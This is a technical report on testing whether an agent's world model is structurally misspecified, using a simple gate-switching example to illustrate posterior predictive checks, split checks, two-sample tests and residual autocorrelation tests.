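# Detecting that an agent's world model is structurally misspecified

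## What structural misspecification is, and the example used to test for it

An agent is any system that observes its surroundings, acts, and observes what happens next, such as a warehouse robot, a trading program, or a language model that works through a task with tools. Its world model is the part that predicts what will follow from its actions. A world model is structurally misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches how the world behaves. More data does not fix this, because it only moves the agent towards the least inaccurate of the available settings, and the agent usually grows more confident as it does so.

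*Unknown Unknowns* (Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues, 2026), a review of misspecification in machine learning for physics, recalls that in 1998 two groups of astronomers expected to measure a slowdown in cosmic expansion but found an acceleration. Better estimates of the quantities in their model would not have helped, because the model had no cosmological constant. According to the review, physicists discuss this kind of problem as systematics, statisticians as model misspecification and machine-learning researchers as distribution shift, and the three concepts overlap heavily.

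### World models, hypothesis classes and parameter uncertainty

The term "world model" is used loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds it applied to predictive dynamics models, learned simulators, and models that generate future observations and actions together. A narrower definition from reinforcement learning is more useful for testing. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as any approximation, with bounded error, of the environment's transition function, which specifies the probability of each next state given the current state and action.

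A world model in this sense need not be a separate component. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent achieves a wide enough range of multi-step goals nearly as reliably as the best possible agent, its policy (the rule by which it picks actions) already encodes such an approximation. Their algorithm offers the policy a choice between two incompatible goals, infers from the choice which goal is the more achievable, and works back from many such choices to the transition probabilities. Suppose the agent's success rate falls short of the best possible by at most a fraction δ on all goals up to n sub-goals deep. Then the recovered estimate of a transition with true probability P is off by at most

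√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P = 0.7, n = 50 and δ = 0.1, that comes to about 0.10. The bound is loose in relative terms for rare transitions, so a competent agent can still be badly wrong about unusual events. There is no useful bound for agents that pursue only immediate goals. The proof assumes a fully observed environment with fixed transition probabilities, but a later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result beyond that setting.

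The hypothesis class is the set of all worlds the model can represent, one for each setting of its parameters. A model of a coin with unknown bias has one member for every bias between 0 and 1. Parameter uncertainty means not knowing which member is right when one of them is. *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (Kato, Tax and Loog, 2022) treats parameter uncertainty as the gap between the model fitted to the available data and the model the same procedure would reach with infinite data. It treats misspecification as any gap between that limit and the truth. In the paper's regression example, the real noise has heavy tails but the model assumes Gaussian noise, so no amount of data would make the fitted distribution match the true one.

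Some researchers count misspecification as part of "epistemic uncertainty", meaning uncertainty that more knowledge could reduce. Many others leave it out without saying so, and their figures for epistemic uncertainty are trustworthy only if the model's form is right. Kato and colleagues illustrate the problem with a car at a fork in the road. The sensible predictions are left and right, but the model can predict only a single Gaussian. The best one is centered between the lanes, and an estimate of parameter uncertainty would not reveal the error.

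### The formal condition, and a stronger one

To say how far a class is from the truth one needs a measure of distance, and the standard choice is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. For a true distribution q over outcomes y and a member of the class with parameter θ, it is

D(q ‖ θ) = Σ q(y) ln( q(y) / p(y | θ) ),

the average extra log loss from predicting with the member when q generates the data. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The best-fitting member is the one with the smallest divergence, and the class is misspecified when even that smallest divergence is above zero.

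*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this condition to AI agents, with the outcome distribution depending on the agent's action. It defines the best-fitting members relative to a policy, weighting the divergence for each action by how often the agent takes it. The best fit therefore depends on what the agent does, and an agent's own choices can produce data that keep confirming its error.

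A model class can get arbitrarily close to the true process even if none of its members is exactly right. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) gives the example of a binary process in which 1s always come in blocks of even length. No chain with a finite memory reproduces this process exactly, but chains with longer memory can bring the divergence as close to zero as one likes. Such a class is technically misspecified but mostly harmless for prediction. The faults that matter here are those that keep the divergence above some positive minimum for every member of the class.

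Cruz-Martinez and colleagues use a stricter definition. They take the truth to include the latent variables and causal structure behind the observations, and they count a model as well specified only if it contains the right causal structure. They acknowledge that no one can test for this directly from the observed data, because a model can pass every available test of fit while producing the right distribution through the wrong process. Their review also reserves "structural" for a missing or wrong piece of the physical theory, and calls a wrong noise distribution "distributional" misspecification. This report uses "structural" more broadly to cover both, since no parameter setting can fix either.

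Kato and colleagues hold that structural misspecification is always present because models are simplifications. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Embedded Agency*. Bayesian theory usually assumes "realizability", which means that the agent's prior gives the true environment at least some probability. But an agent that is part of its environment is smaller than that environment, so it cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it, let alone of every way it might be. Demski and Garrabrant add that an agent could know the true laws and starting conditions but be unable to work out what follows from them. In that case its model class includes the true environment, and the problem is computational. In practice, it seems safe to expect some misspecification in any agent that acts in a rich environment, so the important question is whether it is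 large enough, and in the right part of the model, to cause bad decisions.

### The gate

This report tests every diagnostic on the same small example, a gate that is either open or closed at each step. The agent models the gate as open with the same probability p at every step, independent of everything that came before. It does not know p and starts from a uniform prior, which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. In fact, the gate keeps its state with probability 0.7 at each step and switches with probability 0.3. It is open half the time in the long run, but open and closed steps tend to come in stretches.

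The record consists of 101 consecutive looks. It starts and ends with the gate open, and contains 51 open looks and 30 switches. Because it begins and ends in the same state, 15 of the switches are closings and 15 are openings, which fixes the rest:

| Gate at this look | Open at next look | Closed at next look | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Closed | 15 | 35 | 50 |

At each step the agent can go to the gate for the next step or wait. The reward for going is +1 if the gate is then open and −1.2 if it is closed, and the reward for waiting is 0. Under the agent's model, the expected reward for going is p − 1.2(1 − p), or 2.2p − 1.2, which is positive only when p exceeds about 0.545. After seeing the record, the agent's average estimate of p is 52/103, or 0.505, so it values going at about −0.1 and waits. It waits whatever it has just seen, because in its model the latest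 observation affects the prediction for the next step only by slightly shifting the estimate of p.

That is a mistake half the time. Right after an open look, the gate stays open with probability 0.7 and going is worth +0.34. Right after a closed look, going is worth −0.54, so waiting is correct. An agent that went only after open looks would earn 0.17 per step on average, whereas this agent earns nothing. If an agent maximises its expected payoff and still waits after an open look, an observer can infer, without access to its internals, that it puts the chance of finding the gate open below 0.545.

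The gate satisfies the formal condition because no single value of p is right after both open and closed looks. The member p = 0.7 is exactly right after an open look, and the member p = 0.3 is exactly right after a closed one. The best compromise is p = 0.5, which diverges from the truth by 0.693 − 0.611 = 0.082 nats per step. Over the 100 transitions in the record, this adds up to 8.2 nats, so the record is about 3,700 times as probable under the true process as under the best-fitting member. The agent cannot notice this because the true process is not among the models it compares.

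### Why more data does not reveal the fault

Bayesian learning compares members of the class with one another. At each step, the agent multiplies each member's weight by the probability that member gave the new observation, then rescales the weights to sum to one. A member's likelihood relative to the truth shrinks roughly like e^(−ht), where h is its divergence per step. In a misspecified class, this happens to every member, including the best. But the rescaling divides by an average over the whole class, which in the long run shrinks at the same rate as the best-fitting member's likelihood. This cancels the misfit that all members share, so the weights reflect only the differences between members.

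At the gate, p = 0.5 has a divergence of 0.082 nats per step and p = 0.4 has 0.103. The weight at 0.4 relative to 0.5 therefore falls at about 0.020 nats per step, to roughly an eighth after 100 steps and to about a billionth after 1,000. The 0.082, which is the structural fault, appears nowhere in the agent's posterior (its beliefs after the data). Longer records with the same half-open pattern would give this:

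| Looks | Agent's standard deviation for p | Probability the agent gives to p above 0.545 | Actual error after an open look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.049 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 1,001 | 0.016 | 0.002 | 0.20 |
| 10,001 | 0.005 | effectively 0 | 0.20 |

So after 101 looks, the agent still gives a one-in-five chance that going is worthwhile. After 1,001 looks, it is just as wrong as before but has almost ruled out that possibility.

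The theory behind this pattern goes back to Berk (1966), who proved in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on a set he called the asymptotic carrier. For smooth models with a unique best-fitting member, Kleijn and van der Vaart showed in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (2012) that the posterior shrinks to that member in the shape of a narrowing normal distribution. Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006), shows that even in a very flexible model class, with infinitely many parameters, the posterior concentrates near the closest available point whenever the truth lies at a positive distance from the class.

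Most of these results assume independent observations, but the gate's observations are dependent. Shalizi's theorems allow dependent data and a class in which every hypothesis is wrong, and the posterior still concentrates where the divergence per step is smallest. *Pathwise Concentration Bounds for Bayesian Beliefs* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2021) gives a stronger result for agents that, like the gate agent, treat their data as independent, rightly or wrongly. Their beliefs concentrate exponentially fast on the members that fit the observed frequencies nearly as well as the best one does, for every possible sequence of outcomes, whatever process produced it. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) shows by example that a prior with some weight near the best-fitting member is not always enough for concentration. Shalizi's conditions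 also tie the prior to the process that generates the data, which the agent does not know.

The posterior may never converge. Berk's carrier can contain several points, and his paper gives an example in which this happens. A gate agent that considered only p = 0.3 and p = 0.7 would behave the same way, because both values fit equally badly. Its log odds would move by 0.85 with every look, up for open and down for closed, and it would drift forever between near-certainty in one value and near-certainty in the other. An observer would at least find those swings odd, whereas the ordinary gate agent gives no such sign.

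The agent's error bars are wrong too, even for the long-run open fraction, the one thing it estimates correctly. Kleijn and van der Vaart found that under misspecification Bayesian credible intervals have the right centre but may have the wrong width, so their true coverage can come arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. Successive looks at the gate have a correlation of 0.4, so 101 of them carry less information about the open fraction than 101 independent looks would. The real standard error is about 0.076, but the agent's is 0.049, so its 95 percent interval would contain the true fraction in only about 80 percent of records.

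Demski and Garrabrant argue that Bayesian prediction makes sense without realizability, because the total log loss of the agent's predictions exceeds that of any member by at most minus the logarithm of the member's prior weight. With a continuous range of members, the excess instead grows slowly as the record gets longer. On the gate record, the agent's loss is about 2.1 nats higher than that of its best-fitting member, because the agent has to learn p. This guarantee might be enough for an agent that only had to forecast and whose best member was good. But it is only relative to the class, and Demski and Garrabrant note that it leaves open calibration, estimates of means and of latent variables, and the identification of causal structure. The known optimality results for actions, as opposed to predictions, assume realizability.

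### What a test needs

A statistical test compares the class as a whole with the record, so it can expose a fault that comparing members with one another cannot. A test statistic is a number calculated from the record, such as the count of switches, and chosen because the suspected fault would shift it. The p-value is the probability, if the model were right, of a statistic at least as extreme as the one calculated from the record. A false alarm is the rejection of a model that is right. Rejecting models at p-values below 0.05 gives a false-alarm rate of about 5 percent. Power is the probability that the test detects a fault of a given kind and size.

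Lowering a test's false alarm rate also lowers its power, and the right balance depends on the stakes. Particle physicists require a p-value of about 3 in 10 million before they claim a discovery. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues attribute this strict threshold to impressive anomalies that later disappeared, such as the 2003 pentaquark claims, which reached 4.6 standard deviations but failed to replicate.

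A test has more power to detect a larger fault, and KL divergence measures the fault's size. Shalizi explains that the divergence per step can be read as the fastest exponential rate at which the power of a test between the truth and a given hypothesis can approach 1. The gate's divergence, 0.082 nats per step, is relatively large. If the gate kept its state with probability 0.55, the divergence would be only 0.005 nats per step, and a tester would need a record about sixteen times as long for comparable power.

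According to Cruz-Martinez and colleagues, events count against a model when they occur at the wrong rate, with unexpected properties, or where the model rules them out. An improbable observation alone is not evidence of a fault. For example, ten closed looks in a row have a probability of about one in a thousand under p = 0.5, so a long enough record should contain such a run now and then.

Any diagnostic therefore needs a consequence that every member of the class shares and that the world may violate. At the gate, the order of the looks provides one, but the share of open looks does not, because some value of p can reproduce any share. Under every member, an open look is just as likely after a closed look as after an open one, and all arrangements of 51 open and 50 closed looks are equally probable. In the record, the gate was open after 35 of 50 open looks and after 15 of 50 closed ones.

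## Comparing data simulated from the model with the record

A posterior predictive check tests a whole model class by simulating records from the fitted model and checking whether the real record would be unusual among them. It requires only a model that can generate data, so it works as well for a robot's dynamics model or a video predictor as for the gate. The tester chooses which feature of the data to compare.

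### The procedure and its origins

The check has five steps:

1. Fit the model to the record, which gives a posterior over its parameters.
2. Draw one parameter setting from the posterior.
3. Simulate a replicate from that setting, meaning a record of the same length as the real one.
4. Calculate the chosen statistic T on the replicate.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, and find the fraction of replicates with a statistic at least as extreme as the real one.

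That fraction estimates the posterior predictive p-value,

P( T(y_rep) ≥ T(y) | y ),

where y is the real record and y_rep a replicate. If the suspected fault would make the statistic too low, the inequality points the other way. Because each replicate uses a fresh draw from the posterior, the spread of the replicates includes parameter uncertainty, and a bad estimate is less likely to look like a structural fault.

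The statistician George Box gave the reasoning behind such checks. His *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980) splits a model into a predictive part, used to criticise it, and a posterior part, used to estimate its parameters. His *Ecumenism in Statistics* (1982) explains why Bayes' theorem alone cannot do both jobs. The theorem can compare models with one another, but the essential part of criticism is comparing the record with data the model would generate. His *Sampling inference, Bayes' inference and robustness in the advancement of learning* (1980) reviews predictive checks for features including serial correlation, which is the fault at the gate.

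Box simulated data using parameters drawn from the prior. Rubin (1984), in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*, used the posterior instead, as Guttman had proposed in 1967. Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, allowed statistics that depend on the parameters as well as the data. They also let the tester hold some features of the data, such as the sample size, constant across replicates.

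Their motivating example was a brain scan with gamma-ray counts in 22,464 bins. The fitted image had a chi-squared misfit of about 30,000, and anything above about 23,000 was enough to reject the model. Even if a better model had reduced the misfit to 22,000, that might still have been too high, because fitting a whole image to the counts uses up degrees of freedom and it is hard to determine how many. Simulating data from the model gives a reference distribution for the misfit when theory doesn't provide one.

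In the gate example, the result of the check depends on whether the replicates are drawn from the prior or the posterior. Under the agent's uniform prior, many replicates come from gates that are nearly always open or nearly always closed, and these rarely switch. Prior replicates average 33 switches with a standard deviation of 16, so the 30 in the record look ordinary. After fitting, p is close to 0.5 and the replicates average 49.5 switches with a standard deviation of 5.1, which puts the record nearly four standard deviations below the mean. A vague prior can therefore hide a structural fault that the posterior check detects.

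A prior check can also fail for reasons unrelated to structure. *Answering two questions, one about Bayesian post-selection inference and one about prior* (2024) distinguishes three uses of a prior: as a best guess at the process that generates the data, as a statement of belief about the members of the class, and as a way to stabilise the fit. A prior chosen to stabilise the fit can do so even if it generates data very different from the real data.

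### The gate record and the choice of statistic

Two statistics give opposite results on the same record:

| Statistic | Real record | Replicates (mean ± standard deviation) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of open looks | 51 | 51.0 ± 7.0 | 0.53 |
| Number of switches | 30 | 49.5 ± 5.1 | about 0.0001 |

The model fits the number of open looks by construction, because the agent estimates p from the same record. If the gate had been open 90 times, the agent would have estimated p at about 0.88, the replicates would have averaged 89 open looks, and the p-value would again have been near one half. In a reply reproduced in Mayo's *Gelman at the PSA* (2016), the statistician Andrew Gelman says such a result is not a problem, because it concerns an aspect of the data that the model fits almost automatically. That is fair as long as nobody counts the result as the model passing a test.

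Thirty switches would be unlikely at any value of p near 0.5. A tester who ran only 1,000 replicates would probably find none with so few switches, and could report only that the p-value is below about 1 in 1,000, but that would be enough. *Posterior predictive checking*, a textbook chapter, applies the same statistic to a basketball player with one long hot streak, one long cold streak and a single switch between them. *Checking the asumption of independence in binomial trials using posterior predictive checking* also uses it, and works through the independence check in code.

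A good statistic measures something that the agent's choices depend on and that the model was not fitted to reproduce. At the gate, the right choice depends on whether the result of the last look changes the chance of finding the gate open, so the obvious statistic is the share of open looks followed by another open look. This share is 0.70 in the record and 0.50 ± 0.09 in the replicates, which gives a p-value of about 0.01. This is weaker evidence than the switch count, because it uses only half the transitions and because a higher p could explain part of the excess. Subtracting the share of closed looks followed by an open one, which is 0.30, removes most of the dependence on p. The difference of 0.40 is about four standard deviations from what the model predicts.

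The switch count also misses some faults. Suppose a gate copies its state from two steps earlier with probability 0.7 and otherwise takes the opposite state. The agent's model is just as wrong about this gate, at 0.082 nats per step, but the switch count doesn't reveal the error because successive looks are independent and the gate switches half the time. The tester would have to compare looks two steps apart. A person or language model proposing statistics therefore needs some idea of what might be wrong. Planting a known fault in simulated data shows which statistics respond to it.

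### The cost of using the record twice

A posterior predictive check uses the record twice, to fit the model and to test it. Fitting makes the simulated data more like the record, so the statistic computed from the record tends to fall near the middle of the simulated values even when the model is wrong. The check is therefore conservative, meaning it rejects the model less often than its threshold suggests.

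In *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019) describe an extreme case in which the model assumes Gaussian data with an unknown mean, but the real data come from a Cauchy distribution, which has far heavier tails. If the statistic is the sample mean, the p-value converges to 0.5 as the sample grows, just as it would if the data were Gaussian, because the check only compares the sample mean with a posterior mean that has moved to match it. In general, a statistic perfectly correlated with the fitted parameters always gives a p-value of 0.5. A statistic independent of them gives uniform p-values when the model is right, so the check is calibrated, meaning that its false-alarm rate equals the threshold.

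The switch count works well at the gate because, with p near 0.5, it is almost uncorrelated with the estimate of p. At a gate that was open 90 percent of the time, the predicted number of switches would change with the estimate, so fitting p would hide part of the fault. Holding features of the data constant avoids this problem. If every replicate must have exactly 51 open looks, the distribution of the switch count no longer depends on p, and there is no parameter to fit. The probability of 30 or fewer switches is then about 1 in 40,000, so the ordinary check was somewhat conservative even with p near 0.5.

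Few models allow such a neat solution. *Bayesian Checking of the Second Levels of Hierarchical Models* (2008) simulated 1,000 data sets from a correct model and found that the p-values clustered around 0.5. Increasing the number of groups from 100 to 200 made little difference. *Identifiability and Falsifiability* (2023) credits Meng with showing the general result that posterior predictive p-values, averaged over the prior, are less spread out than uniform ones.

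A posterior predictive check can reject a correct model more often than its threshold implies, even though its p-values are less spread out than uniform ones. *Posterior predictive p-values and the convex order* (2014) constructs cases in which a check with threshold α rejects a correct model with probability 2α. This can happen when different data count as extreme under different parameter settings and the posterior does not settle on one setting. Meng's result shows that the probability cannot exceed 2α.

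Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk (2005), in *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values*, proposed calibrating the check with a second round of simulation. The tester generates many data sets from the prior and the model, runs the whole check on each, and sees where the real p-value falls among the simulated ones. The calibrated p-value is uniformly distributed when the model is right, but Moran and colleagues showed that in the Gaussian and Cauchy case it is also uniform when the model is wrong. Calibration corrects the p-value's scale but cannot add information that the statistic lacks.

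Some statisticians do not want the calibration. Gelman (2014), in *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks*, calls the non-uniformity "a feature not a bug". He reads the p-value directly, as the probability that replicated data would be more extreme than the real data, though he prefers graphs to p-values. He thinks the need for calibration depends on whether the goal is to reject at a specified rate or to explore how the model misfits. *Identifiability and Falsifiability* replies that p-values that are too large also mislead someone who is exploring misfit to improve a model step by step.

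This objection seems right to me for large p-values, but it matters much less for small ones. A p-value of 1 in 10,000 is still strong evidence against the model even if the false-alarm rate is twice the nominal one. A p-value of 0.5 means little unless the tester knows that fitting the model could not have produced it.

### Holdout and split checks

The simplest remedy is to fit the model to one part of the data and test it on another. The tester draws parameters from the posterior given the first part, uses them to simulate replicates the size of the second part, and finds where the second part's statistic falls among those of the replicates. Moran and colleagues call this a holdout predictive check. Li and Huggins (2022) independently arrived at the same method in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* and call it a single split check.

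Splitting the record leaves less data for the test. If the gate's switches are spread evenly, an agent that fits p to the first half of the record will predict about 24.5 switches in the second half and find 15. The p-value is about 0.007, compared with 0.0001 for the full record. The result also depends on where the tester splits the record.

Li and Huggins proved what the tester gets in return, assuming independent observations and a statistic that is approximately normal in large samples. If the model is right, the p-value becomes uniform as the data grow. If the model is wrong, power depends on whether the best-fitting member gets the long-run average of the statistic right. When it does not, power approaches 1. When it does, the probability of rejection at a two-sided threshold of 0.05 settles at

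2Φ(−1.96/ρ),

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and ρ compares the real variability of the statistic and of the fitted parameters with the variability the model implies. More data do not improve this figure.

Their Gaussian example has an unknown mean and an assumed standard deviation σ, while the real standard deviation is σ₀. With the sample mean as the statistic, ρ = σ₀/σ. If the real noise is twice what the model assumes, the check rejects about 33 percent of the time. If it is half, the check rejects about once in 11,000 tries, far less often than it would reject a correct model. The check therefore cannot reliably detect an assumed variance that is too large, however large it is. An agent with this fault would be too cautious. A check on the sample variance would detect the fault, because the model cannot reproduce the average sample variance of the real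 data.

For the gate, the best-fitting member predicts a switch at 50 percent of steps, but the real rate is 30 percent, so a split check on switches gains power as the record grows. The same member matches the long-run share of open looks but understates how much that share varies between records, so a split check on open looks would reject about 20 percent of the time, however long the record was.

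Li and Huggins devised the divided split check to detect these subtler faults. The tester divides the data into k parts, runs a single split check on each, and uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to see whether the k p-values look uniform. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures how far a set of numbers departs from a given distribution. If the model's variance is too large, the p-values bunch around the middle, and the test detects this even though no single p-value is small. The divided check's power approaches 1 whenever the individual p-values remain non-uniform. For well-behaved models, Li and Huggins recommend setting k just below the square root of the number of observations.

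One comparison of the methods used a Poisson model, which forces the variance of a count to equal its mean. The test statistic was the sample mean, and the data sets had up to 50,000 observations. The posterior predictive check had zero power at every degree of misfit tested. The single split check had almost no power when the real variance was below the model's, and its power levelled off near 0.9 when the real variance was 201 times the model's. The divided check reached full power in every case except the mildest, where the real variance was 90 percent of the model's.

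The divided check needs a lot of data, though. On 66 measurements of the speed of light that Simon Newcomb made in 1882, a normal model misses a heavy left tail. The posterior predictive check gave two-sided p-values of 0.004 for the 5th percentile and 0.944 for the standard deviation, which the model fits directly. The single split check gave 0.012 and less than 0.001 for the same two statistics. The divided check's p-values were all at least 0.2. On records of flight delays from New York, with 500 to 5,000 flights in each test, the divided check did best. For a statistic based on the average delay, it quickly reached full power, while the single split check's power stayed near 0.5 and the posterior predictive check had no power.

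Split checks can also raise false alarms. In the Poisson simulations, Li and Huggins put the true parameter at the edge of the prior and increased the prior's weight. The single check's false-alarm rate rose above the intended level once the prior supplied a tenth of the total information, and the divided check's rate did so at a hundredth. Split checks can also have less power than the posterior predictive check, as they did when the noise within groups had twice the variance the model assumed.

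The experiments by Moran and colleagues give some further support, but several concern overfitting rather than structural misspecification. In one, a regression with 100 coefficients and 50 observations has too loose a prior. The model class contains the true coefficients, but the holdout check still rejects the model, while the posterior predictive check does not. A more relevant experiment fitted a linear factor model to data generated by nonlinear functions. The holdout check rejected the model in 63.2 percent of trials, and the posterior predictive check rejected it in 12.6 percent.

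They also fitted topic models, which treat each document as a mixture of themes, to 100,000 *New York Times* articles. The holdout check began to reject models beyond about 200 topics, where they were overfitting, but it did not reject models with very few. They had seen a similar result with mixture models that had too few components, whose broader predictions compensated for the missing structure. This resembles the Gaussian model with too much variance. The gap is worrying for testing world models, because a model that lacks an important part of the world may predict vaguely and so pass the check.

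### Checks on trajectories

An agent's record contains both actions and observations, so each replicate needs both. The tester can replay the recorded actions and simulate only the observations. This is sound if the agent's actions did not depend on its observations. Replay works for the gate agent because it always waits.

Replay can wrongly reject a correct model when the agent reacts to its observations. Suppose an agent goes to the gate only after a look shows it open, and the statistic is the share of its trips that follow such a look. In the real record the share is 1. If the tester keeps the trips where they were and simulates new looks with p = 0.5, the share falls to about one half, and the check rejects the model even if the gate is independent from step to step. Resampling the actions by running the agent's policy on the simulated observations avoids this, but it requires access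 to the policy and, if the agent was learning, to the version it used at each step. A third option is to keep the real history up to each step and simulate only the next observation. This works with agents that react and prevents errors from accumulating over a long simulation, although those errors may matter to an agent that plans far ahead.

Splits also have to keep most neighbouring looks together. If a tester assigns the gate's looks to two halves at random, many neighbours are separated and neither half shows the real switches. Li and Huggins describe two alternatives. In an extrapolated split, the tester fits the model to the first part of the series and tests it on the rest. In an interpolated split, the tester cuts the series into short blocks, fits the model to the start of each block and tests it on the remainder.

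Interpolated and extrapolated splits can give different results, and an agent that will act after its training ends needs the extrapolated one. On the flight delays, a more flexible regression model had a p-value of 0.626 with an interpolated split and less than 0.001 with an extrapolated one, so it filled gaps in the period it was fitted to much better than it predicted the future. The ordinary posterior predictive check gave a p-value of 0.132, which did not reveal the problem. For daily births in the United States from 1969 to 1988, the test statistics were autocorrelations, which use the same idea as counting switches. An elaborate model with weekly and yearly effects passed the interpolated check at many lags but failed the extrapolated check at every lag above zero.

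When the record consists of separate episodes, the tester can hold out whole episodes or the end of each one. Simulations by Li and Huggins on grouped data suggest that holding out whole groups is best for detecting faults in how the model describes differences between groups, and splitting each group is best for faults in how it describes observations within a group. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues advise splitting along physically meaningful boundaries, such as energy ranges or different experiments. Cosmologists do this when they fit a model to radiation from the early universe, use it to predict the expansion rate, and compare that with the rate measured from later objects. The two rates disagree, and nobody yet knows whether the model or the measurements are wrong. A tester might similarly fit a robot's model to data from one building and test it on data from another.

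### Camera images and other high-dimensional data

A video frame has too many features for a tester to check each one with its own statistic. A two-sample test instead compares the real and simulated data as a whole. In a classifier two-sample test, the tester trains a classifier to tell windows of real trajectories from windows of simulated ones, then measures its accuracy on windows it was not trained on. If the accuracy is significantly above one half, the model is detectably wrong.

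How well a classifier can do depends on how many consecutive looks at the gate each window contains. With single looks, even the best classifier would be right only half the time, because the gate is open equally often in the real and simulated data. With pairs, it could guess "real" whenever the two looks match and be right 60 percent of the time. With windows of ten looks, the best possible accuracy is about 74 percent. The tester would need about 150 test pairs, half of them simulated, to distinguish 60 percent accuracy from chance with a power of 0.8.

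Cruz-Martinez and colleagues warn that a classifier can score very highly by exploiting a tiny difference between the two distributions, so its accuracy does not measure how far apart they are. A video model might fail because its shadows are slightly too smooth, a flaw that a robot could safely ignore. The result also depends on how well the classifier was trained, so a failure to tell the samples apart may only reflect a poor classifier.

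The maximum mean discrepancy does give a distance. It relies on a kernel k, a function that scores how similar two windows are. With x and x′ as independent real windows and z and z′ as independent simulated ones, its square is

MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(z, z′) − 2 E k(x, z).

MMD² is positive if real windows resemble one another more than they resemble simulated ones. Suppose the kernel is 1 when two windows contain the same pair of looks at the gate and 0 otherwise. The real probabilities of the four possible pairs are 0.35, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.35, while the model with p = 0.5 gives 0.25 to each, so MMD² is 4 × 0.1² = 0.04. A kernel that multiplied the numbers of open looks in the two windows would give zero, because it would compare only the average number of open looks, which is the same in real and simulated windows. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues list this dependence on the kernel as the method's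 main caveat, and choosing a kernel is another form of the problem of choosing a statistic.

To judge whether an estimated distance is larger than chance would produce, the tester can shuffle the "real" and "simulated" labels many times and recalculate the distance each time. With trajectories, the tester should shuffle the labels between whole episodes, because windows from the same episode resemble one another. Shuffling the windows' labels separately would repeat the gate agent's mistake of treating them as independent.

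## Testing prediction errors for leftover structure

A world model makes a prediction at every step, and the next observation reveals the error. If the model is right, nothing known before a prediction should predict its standardised error. Write y_t for the outcome at step t, and μ_t and σ_t for the mean and standard deviation the model predicted. The residual is r_t = y_t − μ_t, the standardised error is z_t = r_t/σ_t, and a correct model satisfies

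E[z_t | H] = 0 and E[z_t² | H] = 1

for any history H available when it made the prediction. H can include past observations, actions, the time, and anything else the tester recorded, even if the model has no input for it. The tester therefore doesn't need a better model, only a variable that might predict the errors.

The agent's estimate of p is 0.505, so its residual is +0.495 when the gate is open and −0.505 when it is closed. The residuals average to zero over the whole record, but they average +0.195 after a look that found the gate open and −0.205 after one that found it closed, so the last look predicts the error.

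Engineers have long applied this principle to the Kalman filter, an algorithm that tracks a hidden state, such as a vehicle's position, by predicting each measurement and correcting its estimate. They call the filter's one-step residuals innovations. According to *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023), when a filter's model matches the system, its innovations are Gaussian with mean zero, have the covariance the filter predicted, and are uncorrelated over time. Each of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

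### Correlation over time

The autocorrelation at lag k measures how closely residuals k steps apart move together:

ρ_k = Σ (r_t − r̄)(r_{t−k} − r̄) / Σ (r_t − r̄)²,

where r̄ is the average residual, the upper sum runs from t = k + 1 to n and the lower one from 1 to n. For the gate record the two sums at lag one are 10.0 and 25.2, so ρ₁ is about 0.40. The Ljung–Box statistic combines the first h lags:

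Q = n(n + 2) Σ ρ_k² / (n − k), summed over k = 1 to h.

If the residuals are independent, Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with h degrees of freedom. The tester subtracts one degree for each autoregressive or moving-average coefficient fitted to the same series, but the gate agent fitted none. With h = 1, Q is 101 × 103 × 0.157/100, or about 16.3. This exceeds the 5 percent threshold of 3.84 for one degree of freedom, and the p-value is about 0.00005. This is nearly the same evidence as the switch count, because when a gate is open half the time, fewer switches mean a higher lag-one autocorrelation.

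Including more lags lets the test detect faults at longer delays but makes it less sensitive to a fault at lag one. If the gate's later autocorrelations declined as the true process implies, to 0.16, 0.06 and so on, Q over ten lags would be about 20 and the p-value about 0.03. Testing two lags would detect the gate that copies its state from two steps earlier, which counting switches did not detect, with Q near 17 and a p-value of about 0.0002.

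Residuals can be uncorrelated and still depend on one another. Market returns are an example, since large moves tend to follow large moves, whatever their direction. Applying the Ljung–Box test to the squared residuals can detect this kind of dependence.

### Whether the errors are the right size

For an innovation vector ν_t with m components and predicted covariance S_t, the normalised innovation squared is

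ε_t = ν_tᵀ S_t⁻¹ ν_t.

If the model is right, ε_t follows a chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom, and its sum over N steps follows one with Nm degrees of freedom. For 100 measurements of a two-dimensional position, the average should therefore fall between about 1.63 and 2.41 in 95 percent of records. *Invariant Extended Kalman Filtering Using Two Position Receivers for Extended Pose Estimation* (2021) explains that an average above this range means the filter is overconfident or biased. An average below it means the predicted covariances are too large, which *Weak in the NEES?* (2018) calls a pessimistic filter.

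The gate agent passes this test. Its squared standardised errors are all close to 1 and average exactly 1 when p equals the share of open looks. The agent correctly predicts the overall size of its errors but not their timing.

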